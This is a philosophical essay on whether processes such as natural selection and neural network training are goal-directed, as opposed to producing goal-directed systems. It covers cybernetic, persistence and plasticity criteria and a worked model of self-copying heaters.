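# Goal-directed processes and processes that produce goal-directed systems

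## The distinction and the tests of goal-directedness

Roughly, a system is goal-directed if its behaviour tends toward some end state and adjusts to obstacles so that it continues to do so. A process that produces such systems may or may not be goal-directed itself. Being goal-directed is easy to confuse with producing goal-directed systems, especially in discussions of evolution and neural network training, where a process whose individual steps are not guided by a mind produces systems that behave as if they had goals.

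Being goal-directed and producing a goal-directed system are separate properties of a process, and all four combinations occur. An engineer who designs a homing torpedo has a goal, and so does the finished torpedo, which steers toward the noise of a ship. A potter has a goal while making a pot, but the finished pot does not work toward any state. Natural selection has no goal on the usual view (some biologists dispute this), yet it has produced bacteria that swim toward food. Erosion has no goal, and neither does the canyon it forms.

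All four combinations exist, so neither property implies the other, though people make the inference in both directions. The theologian William Paley saw design in the human eye and concluded that there was a designer. Ayala (1970) begins *Teleological Explanations in Evolutionary Biology* with Paley and answers that natural selection, though mechanistic, accounts for the end-directed structures found in organisms. Other people start from the fact that evolution follows no plan and conclude that a salmon's search for its home stream can't really have a goal either. Mid-twentieth-century biologists adopted the word "teleonomy" largely to block this second inference. Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that they wanted to give up the idea that evolution is goal-directed but keep the idea that the organisms it produces are.

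Our judgments about the four pairs rely on intuition, though, and "goal" does not mean quite the same thing in each. The engineer has a goal in the sense of wanting something, while we say the torpedo, which has no wants, has a goal because of how it moves. Applying the distinction to harder cases requires explicit tests and knowledge of how the processes work.

### Natural selection and gradient descent

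Natural selection and the training of a neural network are both selecting processes because each generates or alters candidates and keeps some based on how well they perform. The resulting organism or trained network is the product of the process.

Ayala defines natural selection as the differential reproduction of genes and gene combinations. In a population of bacteria, for example, copying errors make some cells slightly different from others, and some of the differences pass to their descendants. If one variant turns toward sugar a little more reliably than the rest, its carriers will on average feed better and divide more often, so the next generation will contain a larger share of them. After enough generations, with new copying errors supplying new variants, the population consists of cells that are good at finding sugar. The errors do not occur because they would help, and no step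 involves comparing a cell with some ideal cell. The lineage, meaning a population followed through its descendants over many generations, changes over time, while a single bacterium keeps more or less the genes it started with.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the usual way to train a neural network. A network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. The training program feeds it a small sample of data, computes an error from its outputs, and works out for every weight how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. Then it moves each weight a short way in the direction that lowers the error:

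new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error)

If raising some weight by 0.01 would raise the error by 0.002, the slope is 0.2, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight goes down by 0.02. The program does this for all the weights at once, draws another sample, and repeats, often millions of times. The method is called "stochastic" because it estimates each slope from a small random sample of the data. Unlike natural selection, SGD usually alters a single candidate rather than selecting among many. It also has an explicit quantity to reduce, which people chose. When training stops, the weights stay fixed, and the network runs without the error calculation.

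### Negative feedback

The best-known tests of goal-directedness are the cybernetic criteria, which come out of engineering. They concern how a system behaves and how its parts work together, whether or not it has a mind. They take their name from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines that Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. The founding text is *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. Pickering recounts in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell got there.

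They study an object's inputs and outputs and leave its inner structure aside. They define a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship.

They also distinguished a machine's goal from its maker's. A clock's designer has a purpose, but the clock's hands go round without moving toward any final condition. A marksman may use a gun to hit a target, but the gun can just as well be fired at random. So they put the clock and the gun in the same class as the pot. They considered a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism different, because pursuing the target is intrinsic to how the machine performs.

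Negative feedback makes the difference. In negative feedback, the distance from a target state causes a change that reduces that distance. Suppose the torpedo checks its bearing at intervals, finds the ship *e* degrees off its nose, and turns toward it by *k* times *e*. The error that remains is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* at 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With *k* at 2.2, the torpedo turns in the right direction but too far, so the ship is then 12 degrees off on the other side, then 14.4 degrees off on the first side, and the swings keep growing. Any *k* between 0 and 2 reduces the error (ignoring the motion of the ship and the delay in the steering). Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure, without the algebra, in a light-seeking machine that overreacts and misses. They compare it to patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and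 more widely as they bring a glass of water to their mouths.

The torpedo steers by the ship's noise as it arrives, and the later collision causes none of the steering. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow thought that teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had been discredited chiefly because people defined it as a cause that comes after its effect. They proposed to drop that part of the definition and keep the notion of purpose.

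They require signals from the goal only "at some time", so they class a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful even though it may be too fast for any visual report to correct it midway. They reserve the word "teleological" for behaviour that such signals correct along the way. Prediction is not required either. A cat runs to where the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and both have feedback. If the test required prediction, anything as simple as a bacterium would fail it.

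### Persistence and plasticity

Gerd Sommerhoff, in a 1950 book, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, in work from the 1950s to the 1970s, looked for a more general description that would fit human agents, organisms without beliefs, and machines. Nagel settled on two properties. Persistence is returning to the path toward an end state after a disturbance. Plasticity is reaching the same end state from many starting points or by many routes. A homing torpedo has both properties. It returns to its course after a current pushes it sideways, and it will reach the ship whether the submarine fires from the north or from the east. An old-fashioned torpedo that runs straight has neither, so whether it hits depends on how well the crew aims it.

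Nagel's example is the water content of the blood, which stays near 90% in mammals. Bedau explains in *Goal-directed systems and the good* that the kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change in the direction that restores the concentration. Bedau defines the two criteria, persistence and plasticity, in terms of forces. Deflecting forces push a system away from the goal state and restoring forces push it back. The system is persistent if, within limits, the restoring forces eventually balance the deflecting ones, and it is plastic if the restoring forces can vary in strength and direction.

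The words "within limits" do a good deal of work. No torpedo recovers from a jammed rudder, and a system can be goal-directed and fail. Both properties are also relative to a state that somebody has to name beforehand. One asks whether the torpedo is persistent with respect to reaching the ship, and the answer with respect to reaching the coast would be no. A defective system raises an awkward case. A torpedo with a miswired sensor might home, persistently and plastically, on the submarine that fired it. By these criteria that is its goal, and anyone who wants to say that the torpedo is malfunctioning needs some further fact, such as what the designer intended or what the device is for. (What a thing is for is its function, which is not the same as a goal: a stag's antlers, as Okasha points out, are for something but aren't trying to get anywhere.)

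### The marble in the bowl

A marble released anywhere on the rim of a bowl ends up at the bottom, and if flicked, it comes back. The marble is plastic and persistent with respect to the bottom of the bowl, and so is a pendulum with respect to hanging straight down. The marble's distance from the bottom even causes the pull that reduces it, which looks like negative feedback. Yet almost nobody wants to call the marble goal-directed. Nagel admitted that without some further restriction, the term would cover nearly every process that settles into an equilibrium and would be useless.

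So he added a third requirement, taken from Sommerhoff, that the variables governing the system must be independent of one another, or "orthogonal". At any given moment, within limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others. The marble fails this requirement because once it is 3 centimetres up the side of a given bowl, gravity and the slope fix the force on it. The torpedo meets it because the angle of the rudder and the bearing of the ship are correlated only through the cable between sensor and rudder. If the cable is cut, any rudder angle can occur with any bearing.

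Nagel's example was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that swing outward as a steam engine speeds up, closing the throttle. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms.

It is hard to say which variables have to be independent. Bedau considers six readings of this requirement and finds a counterexample to each.

| Reading of the condition | Bedau's objection |
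|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature gets in |
| At least two independent restoring forces govern it | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet gets in |
| The restoring forces are independent but coordinated | The blood-water system drops out, because kidneys and muscles each respond only to the blood |
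| The deflecting forces are independent of the restoring forces | Most working goal-directed systems drop out, because in them the two forces balance |
| The same, apart from the balance that the system itself brings about | The marble gets back in: shatter the bowl and the balance disappears there too |
| The causal link between deflecting and restoring forces is not simple and direct | A pendulum with enough pointless machinery attached gets in |

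The fifth reading, the serious one, was Nagel's own reply to an earlier critic, Andrew Woodfield. It captures the point of the governor example, that the balance should come from how somebody or something has put the system together and not from the laws of nature alone. But the marble's return to the bottom also depends on how the system is put together. If the bowl is turned over, the marble will run away from the spot where it used to settle, much as a rudder will turn the wrong way if its cable is connected the wrong way round. Both cases depend on a particular structure as well as on laws of nature. The condition also depends on what people know. As *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures* (Suppes 2012) summarizes it, the condition requires variables that no *known* law connects in a determinate way. Nagel accepted that the same system could therefore lose its goal when physics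 advances.

There are ways around the problem, but all have drawbacks. The 1943 scheme excludes the marble because it allows purpose only in active behaviour, in which the object itself supplies the energy. A rolling marble uses energy it got from whoever lifted it. But Rosenblueth and colleagues give a bird's soaring flight as an example of passive behaviour, so the scheme would also exclude a gull that glides home on the wind. Some later writers keep persistence and plasticity but drop the independence condition.

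Bedau concludes that goal-directedness requires value, which the marble lacks because its return to the bottom of the bowl does nobody any good. If an animal's organ of balance consisted of a marble-like body in a bowl-like cavity, the body would roll just as the marble does, but it would be part of a goal-directed system. Bedau argues that the difference is that its rolling benefits the animal. This is a good counterexample to the view that goal-directedness depends on complicated machinery. But if he is right, examining how something works is not enough to settle whether it is goal-directed. One also has to decide what counts as a benefit and to whom, and for a process like natural selection it is far from obvious who or what the beneficiary would be.

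My reading of the dispute would be too strong if it made the condition worthless.

This criterion still separates the marble from the torpedo, and it reflects a real difference in whether a separable part does the correcting. But it is a rough guide with disputed boundaries, and a verdict based on it alone deserves less confidence than one based on persistence or plasticity.

### Intentions and programs

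In his 1977 lectures, Nagel sorted accounts of goal-directedness into three families. He favoured the "system-property" view, which includes the cybernetic criteria and holds that whether a system is goal-directed depends on how its parts are organised. Of the other two, one requires the system to have an intention and the other requires it to contain a program.

On the intentional view, the model case is a person who has a goal in mind and acts to reach it. This avoids backward causation, because the intention comes before the act. Nagel objected that the view cannot make sense of goals in organisms without beliefs, in parts of organisms, or in machines. Woodfield had tried to widen the view to include any process that stems from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. Nagel's counterexample was a tadpole turning into a frog, since nothing in the tadpole's genetic material resembles a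 desire. Okasha thinks this reply is strong, but adds that Woodfield may still be right in suggesting, more broadly, that talk of goals in biology always carries some anthropomorphism.

The program view replaces the intention with a set of instructions. Its best-known defender, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, held that a process is goal-directed in the relevant sense when it "owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program" (quoted in Vitale 2021, *The Teleological Program*). Nagel's best objection is that the knee-jerk reflex runs on a built-in program but does not persist toward anything, and few people would say that it has a goal. He also argued that because nobody can see the program, our judgements about goals must rest on something else. This argument is weaker because, as Okasha notes, it confuses what makes a process goal-directed with how an observer finds out that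 it is.

Definitions of this kind can also confuse description with explanation. Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, distinguishes describing something as end-directed from explaining why it is so, and observes that biologists had to recognise adaptations before Darwin's theory could explain them. He finds that later uses of "teleonomic" blur this distinction. The psychologist Guy Cellerier, for example, reserved the word for systems that arose from the evolution of self-replicating systems. Including a system's origin in the test assumes part of the answer to the question about process and product. The cybernetic criteria avoid this problem because one can apply them to a torpedo or a bacterium without knowing where it came from.

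The engineer, who has intentions and also persists and adapts, passes the tests of all three families. The torpedo and the bacterium meet the cybernetic criteria and plausibly pass the program test, but they fail the intentional test because they have no intentions. Natural selection is not goal-directed on the intentional and program views, because it has no mind and no set of instructions specifies where a lineage should go. The cybernetic criteria require neither a mind nor instructions, so natural selection might still meet them. A population may return to a well-adapted state after a disturbance. SGD computes an error and changes the weights to reduce it, which comes close to the definition of negative feedback. The open questions are whether these processes pass the tests, whether the organisms and networks they produce also pass, and whether process and product, where both pass, are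 directed at the same end.

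## How to apply the tests at two levels, with a worked example

To apply the tests to evolution or the training of a network, we need to specify both an end state and what is supposed to be heading there, which is often unclear. "Evolution aims at fitter organisms" could be a claim about one population, its members or the whole history of life, and evidence for one reading may be irrelevant to another.

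Before testing anything, one should name the system, the variable to follow, the supposed end state, the timescale and the disturbance. Then one causes the disturbance, or finds a case where it happened on its own, and traces what brings the variable back, if anything does.

When a person walks on a hot day, the system is the body, the variable is its core temperature, the end state is about 37 °C, the timescale is several minutes and the disturbance is the heat of the sun. Sweating brings the temperature back. Measuring skin temperature instead would give a very different result, because the skin warms and cools by several degrees, and those changes help keep the core temperature steady.

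The timescale matters just as much. A population of bacteria takes many generations to get better at finding sugar, while a single bacterium corrects its course within seconds. As the biologist Daniel McShea writes in *Teleology*, "Natural selection does not direct the bacterium while it is swimming". Selection explains why the bacterium has the mechanism that steers it. Ten seconds of observation is too short to show how the population behaves in the long run, and an average over a thousand generations doesn't show what single cells do.

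Tracing the correction also guards against drawing the system's boundary in the wrong place. If a toy train comes off its track and a child puts it back, the system that compensates is the train plus the child, not the train alone.

### Which system?

"Evolution" and "training" are both ambiguous among several systems, and so are the words for their products.

| Side | Candidate | What one might follow |
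|---|---|---|
| Process | Population | The average of an inherited trait, over generations |
| Process | Environment | Food supply, climate or number of predators |
| Process | Update rule, the formula that turns slopes into new weights | The error, from one update to the next |
| Process | Whole training loop: the rule, the data, the schedule and the people in charge | The error, over the whole project |
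| Product | Organism | Its temperature or position, over seconds or days |
| Product | Trait | The output of a single mechanism, such as sweating |
| Product | Network | Its output for a given input |
| Product | Deployed system: the network plus the software that acts on its outputs | The state of a task, over many steps |

One example is the claim that evolution drives hospital bacteria toward drug resistance. The population's average resistance rises while doctors use the drug and may fall when they stop. The drug, which is part of the environment, determines where the population is heading but does not respond to the bacteria. If the claim is about persistence, it must be about the population, or about the population and its environment together.

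With training, the choice of system can reverse the verdict. Suppose that the step size is too large, so that the error grows with every update. The update rule goes on applying the same formula and the error never recovers. But an engineer who is watching may stop the run, go back to a saved copy of the weights and restart with smaller steps, after which the error falls. The whole loop, engineer included, has compensated for something that the update rule could not. (One might well reply that in this case the goal was the engineer's.)

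The same problem arises with products. A network that receives one chess position and returns one move has no course to return to. If a program uses that network to play whole games, we can remove its queen and see whether its play still tends toward checkmate. The weights are the same, but only the playing program goes through a series of states that we could disturb. Traits are similarly ambiguous, since a trait may be one part of a correction that only the whole organism carries out.

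### Heaters that copy themselves

In most real cases the two levels are hard to tell apart because organisms are complicated and populations are slow. An artificial case makes it easier. Imagine heaters that copy themselves. Each stands in its own room and has a thermostat, whose set point *s* (in degrees Celsius) it inherits from its parent and keeps for life. A new heater faces one trial before it can copy itself, and it survives with probability

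exp(−(*s* − 20)²/18)

where exp(*x*) means the number 2.718… raised to the power *x*. A heater with a set point of 20 always survives. At 17 the chance is 61%, and at 15 it is 25%. The reason can be purely physical. Say the heaters burn the oil of a plant that shares the room and grows best at 20 degrees. The survivors make enough copies to restore the original number, and then they wear out.

This bell-shaped rule is a standard assumption in evolutionary biology. *The genetics of phenotypic plasticity. XV*, for instance, applies it to the survival of young organisms to adulthood. The paper points out that selection moves the population's average toward the best value when the average is far from it, but mostly removes individuals at the extremes when the average is already close.

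Let the set points start with a mean of 15 and a variance of 1, in a bell-shaped distribution, so that about two thirds of them lie between 14 and 16. A heater at 16 survives 41% of the time and one at 14 only 14% of the time, so the survivors have a higher average than the newcomers did. The exact result, from the equations in *Effective decoupling of mutations and the resulting loss of biodiversity* (2025), is

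mean after selection = (9 × 15 + 1 × 20) / (9 + 1) = 15.5

variance after selection = (9 × 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.9

The 9 is half of the 18 in the survival formula and measures how tolerant the conditions are. The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the best set point. Copying errors then add 0.1 to the variance, which returns it to 1. They do not change the mean, because they are as likely to raise a set point as to lower it. The same calculation applies to the next generation.

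The gap between the mean and 20 therefore shrinks by a tenth each generation, from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and to about 1.74 after ten generations. In general, it shrinks by the fraction *V*/(*V* + 9), where *V* is the variance before selection. With a variance of 3, the fraction would be a quarter. With no variance, the mean would not change, however many heaters died. If there were no copying errors, the variance would shrink over time, and the gap after ten generations would be about 2.37 instead of 1.74.

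These fractions apply when heaters inherit all of the variation. If they inherited only half of it, and the rest came from accidents of assembly, the gap would close by a twentieth per generation, according to the formula in *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features*. Real traits usually depend on many genes. *Polygenic adaptation after a sudden change in environment* derives a similar rule for such traits, with an extra term for lopsided distributions.

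Each heater also acts much faster than the population changes. Every minute, it halves the difference between its room's temperature and its set point. In terms of the torpedo's steering constant *k*, the heater's *k* is 0.5 and the population's is 0.1. The population's *k* can never exceed 1, whatever the variance, so under this rule selection never moves the mean past the best set point.

### Disturbing one level at a time

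Someone briefly opens a window, and a room whose heater has a set point of 20 degrees cools to 16. The error then halves every minute, falling from 4 degrees to an eighth of a degree after five minutes. Meanwhile, the population's mean set point stays the same, because no set point has changed and no heater has died or copied itself.

Once the population has settled at a mean set point of 20, we replace the plant with one that grows best at 25. No heater ever adjusts its own set point in response. A heater set to 20 keeps its room at 20, and brings it back to 20 if someone opens the window. But only about 27% of new heaters now survive the trial, compared with 95% before the change, and those with high set points survive most often. The mean set point therefore rises to 20.5 after one generation, 20.95 after two, and about 23.26 after ten.

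We can also shift the mean itself. If a bad batch of parts lowers every new set point by 2 degrees, the mean then closes a tenth of its gap to the best set point each generation, as it would from any other starting point. The population is therefore both persistent and plastic with respect to a mean at the best set point. The heater is persistent and plastic with respect to a different state, in which its room is at the heater's own set point. A heater with a set point of 15 controls its room well, but it has a one-in-four chance of surviving when the best set point is 20.

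Two further changes separate the levels completely. In the first, the copying stops. The heaters that have passed their trial keep correcting their rooms, but if the best set point moves, there is no next generation to follow it. In the second, the copying resumes with stones in place of the heaters. The stones inherit a shade on a numerical scale instead of a set point and survive by the same formula, so the population's mean shade moves from 15 toward 20 on exactly the same schedule. An individual stone does nothing, so if someone paints it a different shade, it stays that shade.

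Neither level fully corrects a lasting disturbance. If the window stays open and the room loses an extra degree every minute, the heater's corrections balance the loss only when the room is 2 degrees too cold. Likewise, if the best set point rises by 0.1 degrees per generation, the population's mean ends up following 1 degree behind, because it closes a tenth of the gap each generation, which is then just enough to keep pace. This assumes that the variance stays at 1, which may be wrong for real populations. *Strong amplification of quantitative genetic variation* finds that a population can hold far more inherited variation when the optimum wanders slowly than when it is fixed, and more variation means a faster response.

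An observer who assumes that a population must be heading for maximum fitness will also sometimes name the wrong end state. Suppose that copying errors lower the set point by 0.2 degrees on average, while selection raises the mean by a tenth of the gap between it and 20 degrees, where survival is best. The two effects cancel when the gap is 2 degrees, so the population settles at 18 and returns there if disturbed. Lynch and Menor (2025), in *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*, simulated asexual populations under the same kind of survival curve and repeatedly found this sort of mismatch. In their simulations, the direction in which mutations push depends on the genes already present, but a bias in mutation can likewise hold the average away from the optimum indefinitely.

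### What the heaters prove

The heaters and the stones show that a population can compensate when none of its members do anything, and that the members can compensate when the population has stopped changing. Evidence about one level is therefore not evidence about the other. A heater's reliably returning its room to 20 degrees is no reason to think that the population will track a change in the best set point. Likewise, the fact that copying errors are blind doesn't show that the thermostat isn't controlling anything.

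This arithmetic doesn't prove that the population has a goal, since it would also describe the marble in its bowl if the bowl held syrup and the marble covered a tenth of the remaining distance every second. In the heater, the wire from the thermostat to the burner has the same function as the torpedo's cable, and one could cut it. It is less clear what would correspond to that wire in the population. If every heater were supplied with oil from a tank, survival would no longer depend on the set point, and the mean would stop following the best value. This would cut a causal link, but the link consists of many separate deaths, and nothing in the population registers how far the mean is from 20. People who argue over lineages disagree partly about whether a system needs a part that registers this distance in order to have a goal.

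### Measuring persistence and plasticity

So far the verdicts have been all or nothing. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, propose to measure both properties instead, and to put off the search for a definition. Their measure of persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

where *N* is the number of moves, *G* is the number that bring the thing closer to the goal, and *R* is the share that would do so by chance. Something that wanders at random along a line gets closer half of the time, so *R* is 0.5 and *P* comes out near 0. Something that always gets closer has a *P* of 1. For plasticity they plot the length of the path against the starting distance, fit a line with slope *S*, and take *Q* = 1/*S*. If every extra centimetre of starting distance adds 2 centimetres of path, *Q* is 0.5. A thing that always takes the direct route has a *Q* of 1.

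They applied both measures to recordings of *E. coli* bacteria in a narrow channel, where the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily toward one end. The bacteria alternate between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and they swim longer before tumbling when the concentration is rising. In one typical stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 half-second moves (52.3%) went toward higher concentration, which gives a *P* of only about 0.045. Plasticity was much higher, at 0.71 for one finish line and 0.50 for another nearer the source.

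The other subject was a person who searched for a heat source hidden under a metal plate by touching points on a grid with one finger, in 40 runs. The person could feel the heat from about 4 grid units away, and persistence was higher within that range. Of the 120 moves that began between 3 and 4 units from the source, 85 (71%) went closer, compared with 44% expected by chance, so *P* was 0.48. Plasticity was only about 0.18.

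Lee and McShea conclude that goal-directedness is a matter of degree and that it has at least two partly independent components. The first conclusion seems right, since persistence clearly varied with distance from the heat. The figures support the second less strongly. The bacterium scored low on persistence and high on plasticity, and the person scored high on persistence and low on plasticity, but the two set-ups differed so much that Lee and McShea decline to compare the scores. They could measure the bacteria's plasticity only from the tracks that reached the finish line. The person could move only along grid lines, but Lee and McShea measured the starting distance in a straight line. A source 3 units across and 4 units up was therefore 5 units away but took at least 7 moves to reach, so even a perfect searcher would have scored below 1.

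Their thought experiment is a clearer example. One person zigzags toward a goal, nearly always getting closer but only by a little, and so takes a very long path. Another mostly makes small random movements but occasionally goes a long way straight toward the goal. The first is persistent without being very plastic, and the second is the other way round.

Lee and McShea note that the "moves" need not be in physical space, and they mention a thermostat as an example. The same formulas can therefore score both a heater and the population of heaters. A heater's room gets closer to the set point every minute without detours, so the heater has a *P* and a *Q* of 1. The population's mean also gets closer every generation without detours, so the population has the same scores. The measures don't depend on speed, so it doesn't matter that the heater halves its error in a minute while the population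 takes about seven generations.

The population gets a perfect score only if it is very large. In a population of 500, chance differences in survival and copying would move the mean by about 0.045 degrees in a typical generation. When the mean is 1 degree from the best set point, selection moves it by 0.1 degrees, which usually outweighs chance, and *P* is about 0.97. When the mean is 0.2 degrees away, selection moves it by only 0.02 degrees, and *P* drops to about 0.35. Closer still, the mean changes mostly by chance. The formula in *Mean fitness is maximized in small populations under stabilizing selection* implies that it would typically be about a tenth of a degree from the best set point. A single score would not show that the population is strongly persistent far from the end state and barely persistent near it.

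The measures also fit populations less well, because Lee and McShea assume that how a system responds stays constant during the measurement, and a population responds more slowly whenever it loses variation. A high score can't settle whether the population has a goal either, because the marble in syrup would score 1 on both measures. Lee and McShea offer the measures for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system counts as goal-directed.

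## Whether natural selection has goals or only organisms do

Most biologists would object to scoring a population for goal-directedness at all. They hold that organisms have goals and natural selection does not, and many college courses explicitly teach students that evolution is not goal-directed.

Mayr recounts in *Idea of Teleology* that Darwin's evidence for common descent made biologists' acceptance of evolution inevitable, but natural selection took longer to win them over. In the decades around 1900, theories flourished that life drives itself toward greater complexity, perhaps with humans at the top. The philosopher Henri Bergson called this supposed drive the *élan vital*. By the 1950s most professional biologists wanted no association with such ideas, but they still had to describe migrating birds and steady body temperatures, which do seem goal-directed.

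Colin Pittendrigh, a founder of the study of biological clocks, introduced the adjective "teleonomic" in 1958 so that biologists could say that a migration has an end without implying that the end brings itself about. The psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in much the same way about twenty years earlier. Pittendrigh tied end-directedness to biological organisation, which excludes evolution because a population of birds isn't organised the way a bird is.

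Mayr did the most to turn this division into a rule. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993) quotes his 1988 book: "The development or behavior of an individual is purposive; natural selection is definitely not." In his view, a bird that starts its migration acts purposefully because a program in its DNA controls its behavior. He also counts a programmed computer as an individual, and even a pair of breeding birds whose actions follow, so to speak, a single program. He holds that a historical process such as natural selection can't act purposefully, however well adapted its results are.

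Daly's 1991 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, *Natural selection doesn't have goals, but it's the reason organisms do*, states the majority view in its title. The self-copying heaters illustrate the causal claim in the second half of the title. The surviving heaters have set points near 20 degrees because badly set heaters failed their trial. That would be true even if the population also had a goal, so the claim that natural selection has no goals needs separate support.

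### Mayr's reasons and the thermostat

Mayr denies that natural selection has goals because it has no program, no foresight, and no fixed end point, and he tends not to separate these reasons. A thermostat is a good test of each one, because a reason that also rules out thermostats sets a stricter standard than most people intend when they call a system goal-directed.

A simple thermostat contains no instructions. It has a strip of metal that bends as it warms, and a dial that sets how far the strip must bend before the heat goes off. If a program has to be a list of instructions, neither the thermostat nor natural selection has one. But Mayr also describes a program more loosely, as a code of information, and the position of the dial might count as a very short code. The thermostat would then have a program and natural selection still would not, since no part of the heater population records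 that the plant grows best at 20 degrees. This looser definition lets the argument separate the two, but it requires counting a dial setting as a program.

Mayr disagreed with Rosenblueth and his colleagues about thermostats and torpedoes. He argued that the person who sets the thermostat determines the temperature of the house, and that the naval officer determines which ship the torpedo is fired at. He thought feedback only makes the pursuit of a goal more precise. But according to Mayr, natural selection produced the swallow's program. If a goal belongs to whatever set it, then the swallow's goal of reaching a warmer country belongs to natural selection, which is the opposite of what he wanted to show.

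He avoids the problem by treating a program's history as irrelevant. On his view, the behaviour a program controls is goal-directed whether the program came from slow selection, a single lucky mutation or learning. That position is sensible, but it implies that who turned the dial shouldn't matter either.

The argument that natural selection has goals because it anticipates the future is weaker. *How to Carry Out the Adaptationist Program?* (Mayr 1983) stresses the "strictly a posteriori nature of an adaptation", using the example of a clam that kept its anchoring threads into adulthood. The threads may have helped the clam where it lived, and they also made possible a later increase in the diversity of clams, but that increase has no bearing on whether the threads were an adaptation. Ayala similarly argues that the conditions a population will meet in the future cannot affect which of its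 members reproduce now, and notes that most past species have died out without descendants.

Natural selection's lack of foresight shows that it is unlike a person with a plan, but leaves open whether it has goals in the way a bacterium does. A thermostat doesn't plan ahead either. It doesn't warm a room in advance because someone is about to open a window. A swallow does leave before the cold arrives, but the standard explanation is that earlier swallows that left in time raised more young.

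Okasha reports that for Mayr a goal-directed process has an end point and stops on reaching it, as a salmon's journey stops at its home stream. Natural selection doesn't stop in this way, but neither do thermostats or the regulation of body temperature, and Mayr counts the latter as goal-directed. He would do better to require only that the end state be specific and settled beforehand, even if the process then continues. Thermostats meet this requirement.

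Whether natural selection counts as goal-directed depends on how one describes its end state. No lineage heads for a particular kind of animal regardless of its surroundings, just as a torpedo tracking a ship doesn't head for a particular place regardless of where the ship goes. The torpedo's end state is contact with the ship, and "suited to present conditions" is the same sort of relation. Ayala remarks that in a single, uniform and unchanging environment, evolution might conceivably have produced one best-fitted set of genes and then stopped. If so, evolution lacks a fixed end point because environments change, not because of how selection works.

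The best reason to deny that natural selection has goals is therefore that a population contains nothing like the dial. This is a narrower claim than that selection is blind or has no destination, and the reason works only if a goal-directed system must contain something like the dial, which has to be argued for.

### What Ayala calls teleological

In his 1970 paper, Ayala partly disagrees with Mayr. He allows that natural selection is itself teleological, for two reasons. First, selection is a mechanistic process that results in greater reproductive efficiency, so one may call reproductive fitness its goal. Second, it produces and maintains end-directed organs and processes, such as eyes and the control of body temperature. But he denies that selection tends toward any specific kind of organism.

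The argument that selection is teleological because it produces goal-directed organs only moves a label from the product to the process. By the same reasoning, an assembly line would be target-seeking on days when it built homing torpedoes but not on days when it built pots. Selection among the self-copying heaters would be teleological because heaters regulate something, while selection among the stones would not be, even though the process is the same. Using the word this way is harmless as long as nobody takes it as information about selection.

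The appeal to fitness is stronger because it concerns what the process does, regardless of what it produces, so the stones would qualify too. Ayala also says that selection may end in extinction, but a goal-directed system can fail. His own test for teleology is a bigger problem for the argument. To exclude pendulums and chemical buffers, he proposes a criterion of utility, by which a feature is teleological if it is useful to the system that has it and this usefulness explains why it is there. Kidneys meet this criterion. Natural selection may well be useful to a population that has to keep up with a changing climate, but its usefulness doesn't explain why it occurs. It occurs wherever inherited differences affect reproduction, whether or not the population benefits.

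Ayala applies the criterion to the features of organisms and to tools, but never to selection. If he had, he would have had to class selection with the pendulum. So he calls selection teleological in a weaker sense than he does kidneys, and the paper gives no single standard that both meet.

His example of what selection can achieve is more helpful, because it lets us ask where the direction comes from. A few *E. coli* bacteria that cannot grow without histidine, an amino acid, multiply in a broth to between two and three billion. By chance, twenty to thirty of them resist the antibiotic streptomycin. When the experimenter adds streptomycin, only these survive, and within hours they multiply to several billion again. The experimenter then moves them to a plate with streptomycin but no histidine. About a hundred happen to have a mutation that lets them grow without histidine, and they form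 colonies.

The result is a population of cells with both abilities, although the chance of both mutations turning up together in any one cell was about four in ten million billion. Nothing in the bacteria tended toward this combination, since the mutations occur whether or not they are useful. The direction came from the broth and the plate. Somebody prepared these for a purpose, but a pond that went through the same changes by chance would have had the same effect.

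### McShea's directed lineages

McShea builds his case for goals in evolution on this kind of outside direction. He complains that Pittendrigh and Mayr settled the matter by definition. If only organisms, or only things with programs, can be goal-directed, there is no need to look at how lineages behave. So he goes back to persistence and plasticity and asks what gives a system these properties.

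He answers that something larger, which he calls a field, surrounds the system and guides it. For the torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from the ship, and for a bacterium it is the gradient of food. A sea turtle returning to the beach where it hatched is guided by the earth's magnetic field. Because the field extends over the whole region, the turtle can correct its course wherever a current takes it. The turtle can also seem to respond to a beach it will reach only weeks later, because it is responding to a field that is already there.

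A field in this sense must be physical, extend well beyond the thing it guides, and stay stable for a long time compared with that thing's movements. It may have gaps, as a string of waypoints into a harbour does. A billiard ball that strikes another is not a field, because its effect is purely local. McShea presents this structure as an empirical claim about all known goal-directed systems, not as a definition. A car could in principle reach its destination by following a stored list of every turn of the wheel, with no signals from outside, but the slightest error would ruin the trip.

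In evolution, the field guides a lineage. This field is the lineage's ecology, the physical and biological conditions that determine which variants do well. A lineage is much more loosely connected than a bacterium, because most of its members never meet. McShea relies on two precedents from the 1970s. The philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, with a beginning and an end in time, and palaeontologists built models in which species were identical particles that could only split or die out. McShea adds the ability to respond to an ecology.

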